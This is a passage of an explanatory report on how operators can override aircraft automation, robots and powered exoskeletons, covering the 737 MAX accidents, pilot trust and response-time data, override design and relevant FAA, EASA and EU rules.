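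The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing the action, where the average tau for recovery was −0.90. But only two of those experiments measured recovery, so a boundary between the two kinds of automation is still a promising hypothesis. It is at least plausible, because people who still choose each action have to keep following what is going on.

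The participants in most of the 18 experiments were students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As their title indicates, they accepted the null result but denied that the study had tested the effect properly.

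In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning went further and doubted that such data can predict performance in a complex system, because complex systems may be fundamentally different from simple ones. Their view is too pessimistic if it means ignoring the experiments, which are a reason to test how a crew copes when automation fails. But the experiments are a poor basis for predicting how badly the crew will cope, and a null result from one simulator is an equally poor basis for assuming that experts are immune.

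The meta-analysis also covers only failures in which the automation stops and the operator has to do the job alone. On the 737 MAX, the automation kept working against the pilots. Flying skill helps in both cases, but the MAX crews also had to recognise what was opposing them.

### Autopilots that hide a problem

Similar worries arose in autumn 2026 in general aviation, which is private and other non-airline flying. In October, a pilot warned a business aviation safety meeting that crews must know when automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits*. In November, the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US safety group, warned that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skill can contribute to collisions with terrain.

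In *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, Walsh (2026) reports a general aviation safety committee's estimate that about 40 such accidents happen in a typical year, roughly half of them fatal. More than three-quarters happen in daylight. The committee found that automation contributed to accidents in both good and poor visibility, but Walsh does not say how many. Other factors may account for most of the risk. In a study of 41 accidents, 11 pilots who were flying by sight had continued into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 accidents were fatal. Six of those pilots were qualified to fly on instruments.

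The committee's clearest point is that an autopilot can hide a developing problem from the pilot. When ice builds up on the wings, the aircraft needs a higher angle of attack to hold its altitude. A pilot flying by hand would feel the controls changing, but an autopilot raises the nose and trims until it reaches its limit and disconnects, leaving the pilot with an iced aircraft close to a stall. An autopilot can also hold the wings level against an uneven fuel load, so the aircraft starts to roll when the autopilot disconnects.

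The committee recommends that pilots practice hand-flying, which would help with the handover but not with noticing the ice. To notice it, the pilot has to check airspeed and trim while the autopilot still appears to be flying normally. The committee also advises pilots to learn how to disconnect the automation quickly, and it notes that some light-aircraft autopilots do not use terrain data, so pilots can't rely on them to avoid hills.

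### What airline pilots say about AI

Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025. About three-quarters were airline captains or first officers. The table groups the two favourable answers and the two unfavourable ones, and shows them beside the percentage in the paper's text for each question.

| Question | Favourable | Neutral | Unfavourable | Percentage in the paper's text |
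|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI to assist with pilot tasks | 52% | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| Confident that AI decides accurately and in time | 35% | 39% | 27% | 73% |
| Confident that AI is safe and reliable | 33% | 39% | 29% | 71% |
| Important to understand how AI decides | 79% | 15% | 6% | 94% |
| Important to be able to override AI and stay informed | 93% | 6% | 1% | 99% |
| Would trust AI to prevent a mistake without the pilot | 25% | 39% | 36% | 25% |
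| Would trust AI's decision as much as a human's | 17% | 36% | 47% | 17% |

Several of the paper's percentages count neutral answers as agreement. As a result, it reports that nearly three-quarters of pilots are confident in AI's decisions, when only a third said they were. Counting neutral answers separately removes most of the gap the paper has to explain between pilots' high opinion of AI and their low trust in it.

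Demand for an override is overwhelming by any count, although the question combined wanting an override with wanting to stay informed. Wanting an override doesn't imply distrust. A pilot can expect a system to be right nearly every time and still want to be able to override it when it is wrong. Auto GCAS lets its pilots do this, and they came to trust it.

It is less clear what the pilots had in mind when they answered. The survey's introduction gave terrain-warning systems, which follow written rules, as examples of simple AI, and only 61% of the pilots said they saw a clear difference between AI and automation. The answers are better evidence of pilots' general attitude to machines that advise or decide than of their attitude to learned controllers, which few airline pilots can have flown with.

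### When more trust makes things worse

Manufacturers and air forces often treat trust as something to increase. The danger is that a pilot who starts with more trust in the automation needs more evidence to conclude that it is wrong. Suppose a pilot notices a sign of trouble, such as an unexpected pitch change, that is 20 times as likely if the automation is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, each such sign multiplies the odds that the automation is wrong by 20, if the signs are independent. The table shows the probability that pilots with different starting beliefs should then assign to the automation being wrong.

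| Pilot's initial belief that the automation is right | After one sign | After two signs | After three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 99% | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| 90% | 69% | 98% | Over 99% |

If each pilot takes over once an error seems more likely than not, the most trusting pilot needs three signs of error and the least trusting needs only one. The trusting pilot reasons correctly but intervenes late because of an initial belief that may be wrong. A pilot with too little trust, who initially gives the automation a 50% chance of being right, would take over after a sign that is only twice as likely when the automation is wrong as when it is right, and might well switch off a system that is usually right.

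The best row depends on how often the automation is right in that situation. It may be right 99.9% of the time over a year, but far less often when two sensors disagree. Pilots therefore need to know when a system becomes unreliable as well as how reliable it is on average. The conflicting displays gave the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines pilots good reason to doubt the automatic trim only if they knew that it depended on one of the sensors in question.

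Experience does not automatically produce such knowledge. *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) reports two driving-simulator experiments in which people's trust in an automated car rose over their first interactions, fell after a malfunction and then recovered. That recovery makes sense if malfunctions are rare, but if the cause is still present, the driver has only become less watchful before the next malfunction.

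Disuse is the better documented danger with the older ground-collision warnings in fighters, which pilots ignored or switched off. Niedober and colleagues recount that a US defence analysis of 2005–06 found no fall in the rate of ground collisions, despite the many warning systems added. Distrust was probably only part of the reason, since a warning also can't help an unconscious pilot. Urging pilots to trust those systems would have been a poor remedy while so many of the warnings were unnecessary. The designers of Auto GCAS instead reduced nuisance activations, and pilots then came to trust the system.

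### Airline crews and suit wearers

The fighter studies cover an unusual group of people and one rule-based system, which acts rarely and briefly and which pilots can switch off. Some of the 15 American test pilots thought that younger pilots, or those from more conformist cultures, would trust automation more, but these were impressions rather than measurements.

Airline crews probably also prefer systems with few nuisance activations and predictable behaviour. In the FAA's fly-by-wire tests, pilots of a simulated airliner objected to interventions they considered early or unexplained. Reported saves are less likely to build trust among airline crews than among fighter pilots. A fighter pilot who wakes up in a climbing jet knows what happened, but when an airliner's hard limit reduces the effect of a pull on the stick, nobody may ever know whether it prevented a stall. Airline crews also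 can't easily switch such limits off, so flying with them every day is weak evidence of trust.

The comparison is weaker still for suit wearers, because a powered exoskeleton acts on its wearer at every step, while a fighter pilot may go a whole career without an activation. If a suit misjudged one step in 1,000 and its wearer took 5,000 steps a day, it would make five wrong movements a day. The wearer would quickly learn how the suit behaves in ordinary walking, but could still be badly wrong about how it behaves in a stumble or a power failure, which the wearer may never have experienced.

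Many wearers also have less choice. Someone with paralysed legs may doubt that a suit is safe but use it every day because it is the only way to walk. Hours of use would overstate that person's trust. Researchers would have to ask what the wearer avoids doing in the suit, such as taking the stairs alone, and then check whether those are the situations where it fails.

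## Designing an override that works in time

An operator who rightly distrusts a machine still needs time to do something about it. An override helps only if the operator can finish using it before harm becomes unavoidable, which gives a condition with four terms:

$$t_{notice} + t_{diagnose} + t_{act} + t_{recover} < T$$

$T$ starts when the machine begins to do the wrong thing and ends when even an operator with full control could no longer prevent the harm. In a dive, it ends at the last moment for a pull-up, not at impact. The operator first notices the problem, works out what is wrong, and then pulls, presses or switches something. Recovery is the time the machine then takes to come back under useful control, for instance while a motor undoes a bad trim setting.

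Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operator needs 3 seconds to notice a problem, 4 to diagnose it and 1 to act, and the machine then needs 2 to recover. That takes 10 seconds. If only 8 are available, recovery finishes 2 seconds too late, even though the override works perfectly. The table, also with invented numbers, changes one thing at a time.

| Design change | What it alters | Time needed | Time available |
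|---|---|---|---|
| A distinct alert, or a nudge through the handle | Noticing falls from 3 s to 1 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| A message naming the faulty system and the switch to use | Diagnosis falls from 4 s to 2 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| A button under the thumb instead of a switch on a console | Acting falls from 1 s to 0.5 s | 9.5 s | 8 s |
| A cap on how far the machine can move the controls | Recovery falls from 2 s to 1 s | 9 s | 8 s |
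| A slower motor | Time available rises from 8 s to 12 s | 10 s | 12 s |

A better button is the most obvious improvement but helps least, because the other delays still total nine seconds even if the button works instantly. The alert and the message together cut the total delay to six seconds. Only the slower motor is enough by itself, but it also slows the machine's correct actions, which would be unacceptable in a fighter's ground-collision system.

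A tight enough limit on how far the machine can move the controls can remove the deadline for overriding it. If the operator can always keep command of the vehicle, a slow response is tiring but not fatal. The FAA adopted this aim for the 737 MAX's stabilizer after the second accident.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how Boeing had judged the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing made four assumptions about pilots, which were consistent with FAA guidance and which it used for all its models:

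- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve a heavy column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised.

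Together these assumptions imply that noticing, diagnosing and acting take almost no time. The FAA's guidance likewise assumed that heavy control forces would not last "for any significant duration".

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator, which moved the stabilizer as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and watched the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause the movement, so the pilots felt no stick shaker and got no warnings of conflicting speeds and altitudes. Boeing rated the hazard "major", which brings less demanding safety requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and kept that rating after it revised MCAS for lower speeds in 2016.

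On both accident flights and the Lion Air flight before them, the false reading set off the stick shaker and both warnings as well as MCAS. On Ethiopian 302, the captain first trimmed against the automatic movement about 12 seconds after it began, and reversed only part of it. The three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots' responses.

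Multiple alerts slow diagnosis in particular, because each may point to a different checklist. Suppose a crew takes 10 seconds to consider each alert, and the one that matters is equally likely to come anywhere in the order. The crew would finish considering that alert after 10 seconds if it were the only one, and after 30 seconds on average if there were five. The captain who landed safely at Jakarta said his crew had worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, conflicting altitudes and a runaway stabilizer. Research cited by the NTSB also found that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention, so that they respond late or deal with the wrong problem first. The NTSB saw a parallel in Air France 447, where successive failure messages did not help the crew identify the blocked airspeed probes.

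The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it have manufacturers reassess the MAX and other airliners with every alert a failure could produce, and that it notify foreign regulators. The NTSB also called for proven methods of checking assumptions about pilots, and for cockpit tools that show which action matters most. These findings rest on preliminary accident reports, and nobody had compared crews with and without the extra alerts, so they don't show how many seconds the alerts delayed the crews.

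In its later review, the FAA observed two-person crews of Boeing and airline pilots in a simulator. It concluded that no failure of the redesigned trim system would require exceptional skill or immediate action.

### How long pilots take

Designers often have to guess these response times. According to MITRE, a US research organisation, avionics and flight procedures rely on estimates or rules of thumb about how pilots perform. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, found few published response times, partly because manufacturers keep their own data confidential. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, add measurements from 16 Chinese pilots, all of whom had been A320 captains.

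| What the pilots faced | Who took part | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An alert demanding immediate action | Simulator studies of one aircraft, early 1980s | 8–11 s allowed |
| An order to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft | Early simulator study | 1–7 s |
| A similar order, 40 s after a first warning | Later simulator study | Under 2 s on average |
| A wind-shear alert | 8 test pilots; 8 airline pilots | 4.0 s; 4.1 s |
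| A stabilizer failure alert | The same 16 pilots | 5.5 s; 4.9 s |
| Unreliable airspeed, with no alert | The same 16 pilots | 23 s; 43 s |
| An autopilot that levelled off during a descent | 16 pilots at a French aerospace school | 18 s for the 7 who solved it |

In the studies from the early 1980s, pilots took 2 to 3 seconds to detect a message, 5 to 6 to decide what to do and 1 to 2 to begin. The decision took more than half of that time, which is another reason to improve the message before improving the button.

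The gap between 4 seconds and 43 overstates the value of an alert, because Zheng and colleagues timed the two responses differently. For wind shear, they measured from the alert until the pilots pushed the throttles forward. For the airspeed failure, they measured from the blockage until the pilots had levelled the aircraft, which includes any delay before the displays looked wrong and part of the recovery. But in each scenario they timed test pilots and airline pilots the same way, and the test pilots were much faster only when there was no alert. A manufacturer that used test pilots to measure the response to an unannounced fault could therefore underestimate the time airline pilots need by almost half.

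Some pilots also take much longer than average to respond. The airline pilots' times had a standard deviation of about 7 seconds, so if they followed a bell curve, one pilot in 20 would need more than 54 seconds. A stabilizer running continuously at MCAS's 0.27 degrees per second would reach the hypothetical 7.5-degree elevator limit used earlier in about 28 seconds, which leaves ample time for a pilot who responds in 11 seconds but not enough for one who needs 43.

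The 18-second average has a different flaw, because it leaves out the nine pilots who never worked out what was happening when the autopilot levelled off during the descent to keep the aircraft from flying too fast. When the researchers added cues showing that the pilot's input conflicted with the automation, every pilot responded correctly, and faster. Cardosi and colleagues also note that US investigators cited no data for the 35 seconds they allowed the crew of the A320 that landed in the Hudson to recognise the loss of thrust and decide what to do.

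Startle may slow pilots further, but by how much is uncertain. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes a researcher who, citing others' work, said that a strong startle could impair thinking for up to 30 seconds. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller effect. In that study, 26 professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator while classifying spoken numbers as odd or even. Their answers were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, or about 0.2 seconds slower from one end of the scale to the other. Surprise had no significant effect of its own.

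Having to control the aircraft mattered more. An engine failure slowed answers on the number task by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, even after the researchers allowed for startle. In the three scenarios where pilots had to correct the aircraft's motion, their answers stayed slower throughout the 28 seconds measured. A continuous false stall alarm seemed to have a similar effect, although the pilots had nothing to correct. The 737 MAX crews had a continuous false stall warning while they were trying to hold the aircraft level. But the number task measures spare attention, so these delays don't show how much longer a diagnosis would take.

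### Six ways to override a machine

The table compares six ways for an operator to act on the diagnosis. Its entries are an engineering analysis, not accident statistics.

| Override | What it removes | What control remains | Failure shared with the automation | How it could happen by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra force | The machine's hold, while the operator pushes | Full control, with effort | Likely if a computer measures the force | A slumped or stumbling operator |
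| Disconnect button | The automation's commands | Manual control from the current position | Likely if the same computer reads the button | A stray thumb |
| Change of control mode | Some limits or functions | Manual control with less protection | Likely if the same computers run both modes | A sensor fault or the wrong switch |
| Power cutout | The motor, for person and machine alike | Other controls, or a hand wheel | Unlikely if the switch breaks the circuit itself | A wrong diagnosis |
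| Mechanical clutch | The link between motor and moving part | Whatever the operator can move by muscle | None with software, but it can jam | An overload or a snagged lever |
| Emergency stop | Powered motion | Often none | Unlikely if wired separately | A bump, or panic |

Some light aircraft offer several of these at once. Plane & Pilot's *How Safe Is Light Plane Envelope Protection?* describes a Garmin system that resists steep banks, extreme pitch and unsafe speeds even with the autopilot off. The resistance starts gently and grows as the aircraft moves further outside its limits. A pilot can suspend it by holding down a button on the control yoke, or disable it in the settings. In a rival system, switching off the flight director, which displays steering guidance, also switches off the protection but leaves the audible warnings on. This is useful because a pilot who overrides the machine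 may still want its warnings. The magazine calls such systems "very" safe but gives no accident rates.

Requiring the operator to hold a button guards against accidental presses but takes time. In the improved example, which took six of the eight available seconds, a two-second hold would use up the whole margin.

An independent override can still be a poor one if it also disables a control the operator needs. On Ethiopian 302, the switches that cut power to the trim motor stopped MCAS but also disabled the pilots' electric trim. Separate switches for the computer's and the pilots' trim commands would have let the crew stop MCAS and keep their electric trim, although a fault in the shared motor would still require cutting both.

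A clutch does not depend on the software, and in a powered suit it would also disconnect the gearing that makes an unpowered joint hard to turn. But if the clutch opened while a bent knee was carrying weight, the wearer would fall.

### Where an emergency stop is safe

A factory robot can usually stop because its brakes can hold it in place indefinitely. An arm moving at 1 metre per second and braking at 5 m/s² stops within 10 centimetres. But an arm that stops while pressing a person against a wall keeps them pinned, and a gripper that needs power may drop its load when power is cut. Some machines therefore brake under power before cutting it.

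An aircraft in flight has no such resting state, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, switching off every flight computer could also cut the link between the stick and the control surfaces. The nearest equivalent to a stop is steady, straight and level flight, and the light-aircraft systems that Plane & Pilot describes have a button that makes the machine return the aircraft to it. Pressing this emergency button therefore gives the machine more authority, and it helps only if the sensor readings are correct.

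A walking suit is also unsafe to stop in mid-stride, since the wearer's body keeps moving when the joints lock. If the centre of mass is at height $l$ and a distance $d$ behind the toes, the wearer and suit tip over the toes when their speed exceeds roughly

$$v = d\sqrt{g/l}$$

With invented values of 1 metre for $l$ and 20 centimetres for $d$, that speed is 0.63 metres per second. BLEEX, the pair of powered legs developed at Berkeley, walked at 0.9 metres per second. Later in the step, once the body is ahead of the toes, it falls at any speed unless the other foot lands in time. The suit therefore needs to finish the step or lower its wearer before it switches off.

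### Design principles and their costs

Designers should limit the total effect of the machine's interventions as well as the effect of each one. MCAS's limit on each command did not stop the commands from adding up, so the FAA also required a limit on the total. Such limits suit a function that the aircraft can fly without. But if the machine is pulling a jet away from a hillside, a limit low enough to make a false activation harmless could also end the maneuver before the jet is clear.

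Comparing sensors helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of two sensors fails on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. But if 5% of failures come from a shared cause such as ice, both fail on about one flight in 200,000, which is 500 times as often. The two vanes on the Lufthansa A321 failed from a shared cause when they froze. A better comparison would include a different kind of measurement, such as an angle of attack calculated from the aircraft's motion. However, this would produce more false disagreements, each of which switches off a function that may have been working properly.

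The operator must also be able to tell who has control. The most direct evidence comes from the French experiment, where cues enabled all the pilots to solve a problem that most failed without them. An extra indicator can make matters worse in a cockpit already full of alarms, so it must replace or take priority over other alerts.

A faulty computer should not be able to block its own override. On the X-62A, the safety pilot can disconnect the experimental agent and return to the original flight control computer. *Automating the Transition of Lift-to-Cruise eVTOL Aircraft* (Marvakov, 2023) describes a similar design for electric air taxis that take off on rotors and cruise on wings. A highly automated mode handles the transition between rotor and wing flight, and a simpler fallback mode gives the operator full authority in every phase of flight. The procedures also aim to ensure that the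 pilot never has to make an urgent decision. The evidence for this design comes from analysis and simulation. An independent fallback adds weight, can itself fail, and may lack the main system's protections.

After disengagement, the operator has to be able to control the machine from whatever state it is in. At Nagoya, the stabilizer was still near its limit after the autopilot was disconnected. Marvakov therefore has the fallback evaluate the aircraft's state at takeover instead of always starting from the same one. If a motor has moved a part a long way, the override might also return it to a safe position. But that movement would also be automatic and based on measurements that may be wrong, so the operator has to be able to stop it.

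A function the operator has overridden should not resume without notice. MCAS did so on Ethiopian 302 after the crew restored power to the trim motor. The emergency directive that followed the Lion Air accident had told crews to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. A designer can build in that rule by requiring a deliberate reset. Auto GCAS is an exception, because a pilot who is still unconscious may need a second rescue.

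Practice shortens diagnosis only if pilots have to make the diagnosis themselves. An exercise that begins with "the trim has run away, use the switches" trains only the physical response. Landman (2023) compared two ways of practising stalls in a moving simulator. One group let each stall develop, while the other started from a paused situation and recovered at once. In a surprise test, the pilots who had let stalls develop pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall somewhat better, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Landman (2023) favours letting pilots experience the build-up, even if it means departing from normal procedure. Practice with overrides should also include cases in which the machine is right, or pilots may learn to disconnect it whenever it surprises them.

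### When the operator cannot respond

A pilot who has fainted could take any length of time to notice a problem, so no override can be guaranteed to work in time. The machine has to act on its own authority, and an override that is easy to trigger becomes a hazard because a slumped body can lean on the stick. A press, a release and a second press would be better evidence of a conscious pilot than sustained force, but might add a second to the time a conscious pilot needs.

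A pilot can still be blacked out when an automatic pull-up ends, so the autopilot could announce that it is ready to return control and keep flying level until the pilot answers. If the pilot has already overridden it, it could prompt for a response at intervals and, if none comes, announce that it is taking over again.

But a crew handling a real fault may be too busy to answer, and the machine would then take back control while they were still dealing with the fault. One compromise is to let the machine resume control only if its independent sensors agree and a collision is close. This would still leave some unconscious pilots unprotected when a sensor fails, and it could override a conscious pilot if the sensors all gave the same wrong reading.

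## What certification rules and laws require

Whether a crew or a computer should have final control when their commands conflict is partly a legal question. US aviation rules put the pilot in command of the flight, and a separate set of rules determines what the aircraft must let the pilot do.

### Command of the flight

Section 91.3 of the US aviation rules, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if asked.

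This rule gives the pilot authority over other rules but not over machines. A captain in an emergency may ignore an altitude restriction, but has no emergency power to remove a 2.5 g limit from the software. An airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the captain full control and authority "without limitation", but only over other crew members and their duties. Neither rule requires manufacturers to build computers that obey the captain.

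Manufacturers of airliners and other large aeroplanes must meet the FAA's Part 25 standards to get a type certificate, which approves the design.

### Disengaging or overpowering the autopilot

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) set out the present autopilot rule, section 25.1329. The rule, listed in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, requires a quick disconnect control for each pilot on the control wheel or its equivalent. When the autopilot disconnects, both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear. The disconnection may disturb the flight path only slightly in normal conditions. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may disturb the path enough to injure people, though not fatally, as long as recovery does not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

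The autopilot also must not create a potential hazard when the crew applies force to override it. The autopilot's opposing trim at Nagoya is the kind of hazard this clause forbids. But the clause doesn't require the autopilot to give way. It could disconnect under force, yield while staying engaged, or keep resisting if the manufacturer shows that the resistance is harmless. For large helicopters, the eCFR explicitly requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

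The manufacturer also has to assess what would happen if the disconnect button failed, and the worse the consequences, the rarer the failure must be. The ban on hazardous loads and flight path deviations is based on the assumption that the pilot begins to correct the problem "within a reasonable period of time", but the rule doesn't specify a number of seconds.

### Stability systems

Section 25.672 covers automatic systems that an aircraft needs to meet the handling requirements, and Boeing added MCAS to meet those requirements. The FAA's *Stability augmentation and automatic and power-operated systems* (1970) requires a clear warning of any failure that would be unsafe if the pilot did not know about it. The pilot must be able to initially counteract a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal way.

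The word "initially" matters because pilots of the 737 MAX could use the column to hold the nose up against the first unwanted command, but not against several in a row. Another clause requires the aircraft to remain safely controllable after any single failure. In its analysis, the manufacturer defines whether a single failure means one false command or an endless series of them.

The rule also lets the designer choose between an off switch and a control that overpowers the system. If the designer chose the off switch, a crew that pulls on the column may be responding sensibly, but in a way the design does not rely on.

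### Special conditions for hard limits

The FAA has used special conditions, which are rules it writes for novel features of a particular design, to address whether a pilot should be able to exceed a limit that is working as designed. The rules on failures don't settle that question. The FAA Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *FTHWG Phase 2 Final Recommendation Report* (2017) notes that airliners with fly-by-wire and envelope protection had been in service since the late 1980s, but had always been approved under special conditions or their European equivalent.

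The FAA's special conditions for the Airbus A350-900, which are typical, require the limits to take effect smoothly and not to conflict with the pilot's ability to change the flight path, speed or attitude as needed. A failure, including a sensor failure, must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely. This last requirement addresses the danger that frozen vanes caused on the Lufthansa A321.

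The manufacturer and the regulator decide what the pilot needs when they choose the limits during certification. In flight, the computer applies those limits even if the pilot sees a reason to exceed them that the manufacturer and regulator did not foresee. Regulators have approved both the A320's hard limits and the 777's soft ones, so certification has not settled which is better.

### What changed after the 737 MAX

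In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act tightened oversight of the certification work that the FAA delegates to manufacturers, ordered an independent review of Boeing's share of that work, and protected whistleblowers, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. These changes affect who checks a design more than how much control the pilot has.

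The United States Code's *Flight crew alerting* has barred the FAA since 27 December 2022 from certifying a new airliner type unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings, cautions and advisories and helps the crew decide what to deal with first. It exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. The requirement should shorten diagnosis, which was slow on both MAX accident flights.

The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made broader changes, which took effect on 26 September 2024. They came mainly from working groups that began in the 1990s and from NTSB recommendations made between 1999 and 2014, so they are not simply a response to the MAX. Three of the new flight control requirements bear directly on lockouts:

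- The flight control system must not hinder recovery from any attitude, or from any rotation or load factor that could occur in operation.
- The aircraft must indicate when the pilot's main controls are near the limit of their authority.
- The crew must get an alert when the system enters a mode that significantly changes how the aircraft handles.

The FAA added the second requirement because fly-by-wire pilots have no direct tactile link to the control surfaces. A manufacturer can meet it with forces in the stick, like those in the Delft experiments, or with another kind of indication. The third requirement addresses a danger seen on Air France 447, whose crew lost their stall protection without fully understanding the change.

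The first requirement is the most relevant to the argument over China Airlines 006. The FAA explained that no feature should restrict the pilot's ability to recover, but the requirement doesn't specify whether a 2.5 g cap counts as such a restriction.

### How certification counts on the pilot

The 2024 rule also ties the permitted frequency of a failure to its severity.

| Severity | Effect | How rare it must be |
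|---|---|---|
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | Several times in the life of a fleet |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the type, and never from a single failure |

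A failure's severity rating often depends on what the pilots are expected to do. Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation as major because it assumed pilots would respond quickly. A design may rely on one sensor if the worst result of the sensor's failure is major and the failure is rare enough, but never if the result could be catastrophic. An optimistic assumption about pilots can therefore remove the reason for a second sensor.

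The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells manufacturers to check that crews will notice the indications of a failure and can reasonably be expected to act successfully in time. Pilots and human-factors specialists should take part in the review, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. But the FAA doesn't consider it feasible to assign a probability to crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, manufacturers may assume in their analysis that the crew will respond successfully.

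This makes the crew's contribution all or nothing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault occurs once in 10 million flight hours and that one crew in 20 fails to cope and crashes. There would be one crash in 200 million hours, five times the rate of one in a billion hours that the FAA uses for catastrophic failures. Reviewers would have no number to check their judgement of the crew's response against. If they judged it satisfactory, the analysis would count no crashes from this fault. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to change the task or the design.

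Aviation Daily's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reported that the FAA aimed to revise its guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025. Revised figures would help only if they came from pilots typical of airline crews. A review by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, GAMA (2023), covered response times and the choice of representative pilots, and GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a December 2025 guide to choosing such pilots.

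New standards also reach older designs slowly. How far they apply to a modified version of an aircraft depends on the rules under which the FAA approved the original and on how much the design changed.

### AI in the cockpit

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by the role it leaves to the human. At level 1, the AI assists a person, who still decides. At level 2, the person and the AI work as a team, and the AI may take some decisions and actions under the person's oversight. At level 3, the AI acts much more independently. EASA's 2023 AI roadmap splits level 3 according to whether a person can override the machine's decisions, a distinction that Sheridan and Verplank's scale doesn't make. Under that split, the classification of a learned version of Auto GCAS would depend on whether the pilot could cancel the recovery.

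In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2. In September 2026, it moved towards requirements for particular aviation domains. A general specification can require effective oversight, but a flight controller and a maintenance tool give people very different amounts of time to exercise it. The November 2025 proposal did not cover level 3, where the hardest disputes over control arise.

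The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes learned AI, whose behaviour developers fix before use, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because designers and operators should remain responsible for it. The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation, and it doesn't specify when a pilot must be able to override a learned controller.

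### Robots and powered suits

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the stop function to be available at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions. The machine may cut power at once, or brake under power and then cut it. In most cases, this lets whoever presses the button override a factory robot. It helps the wearer of a walking suit less, because they may fall if the suit stops.

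ISO 13482 (2014), on personal care robots, covers some suits worn for physical assistance but excludes medical devices and military robots. It relies mainly on risk assessment, so the manufacturer has to work out what a safe stop would be for a particular suit. Such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

In the United States, a powered leg exoskeleton for people with paralysed or weakened limbs is a class II medical device, which means moderate risk. Section 890.3480 of the federal medical device rules requires bench tests, simulated use, clinical testing, software checks and a training programme. The manufacturer must also test manual override controls "if present", so a suit can reach the market without them if the manufacturer can show that it is safe and effective in other ways. For a wearer who can't stand unaided, an override that released the knees could be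 more dangerous than having no override.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, would generally cover a powered suit made for factory work. The regulation requires an emergency stop that works in every operating mode and halts the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. It exempts machines for which such a stop would not reduce the risk, an exemption that could matter for a suit stopped in mid-stride.

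The regulation also has rules for machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour can evolve. They must stay within their defined task and space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to keep them safe. The regulation sets no time limit for a correction, so this could mean stopping a bad movement within half a second or changing the software between shifts. It also doesn't require that the wearer be able to make the correction.

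### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 comes closest to a general legal right to intervene. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it goes wrong;
- resist the tendency to rely on its output too readily;
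- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The article requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the risks, the degree of autonomy and the setting. It therefore doesn't give everyone who uses a high-risk machine an unconditional override.

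Reversing an output makes sense for software that recommends rejecting a loan, but a powered suit's output may be a torque that has already bent the wearer's knee. The last item is more useful for suits because it requires a safe state as well as a halt. However, the article doesn't define that state, and a suit's safe state changes as the wearer takes each step.

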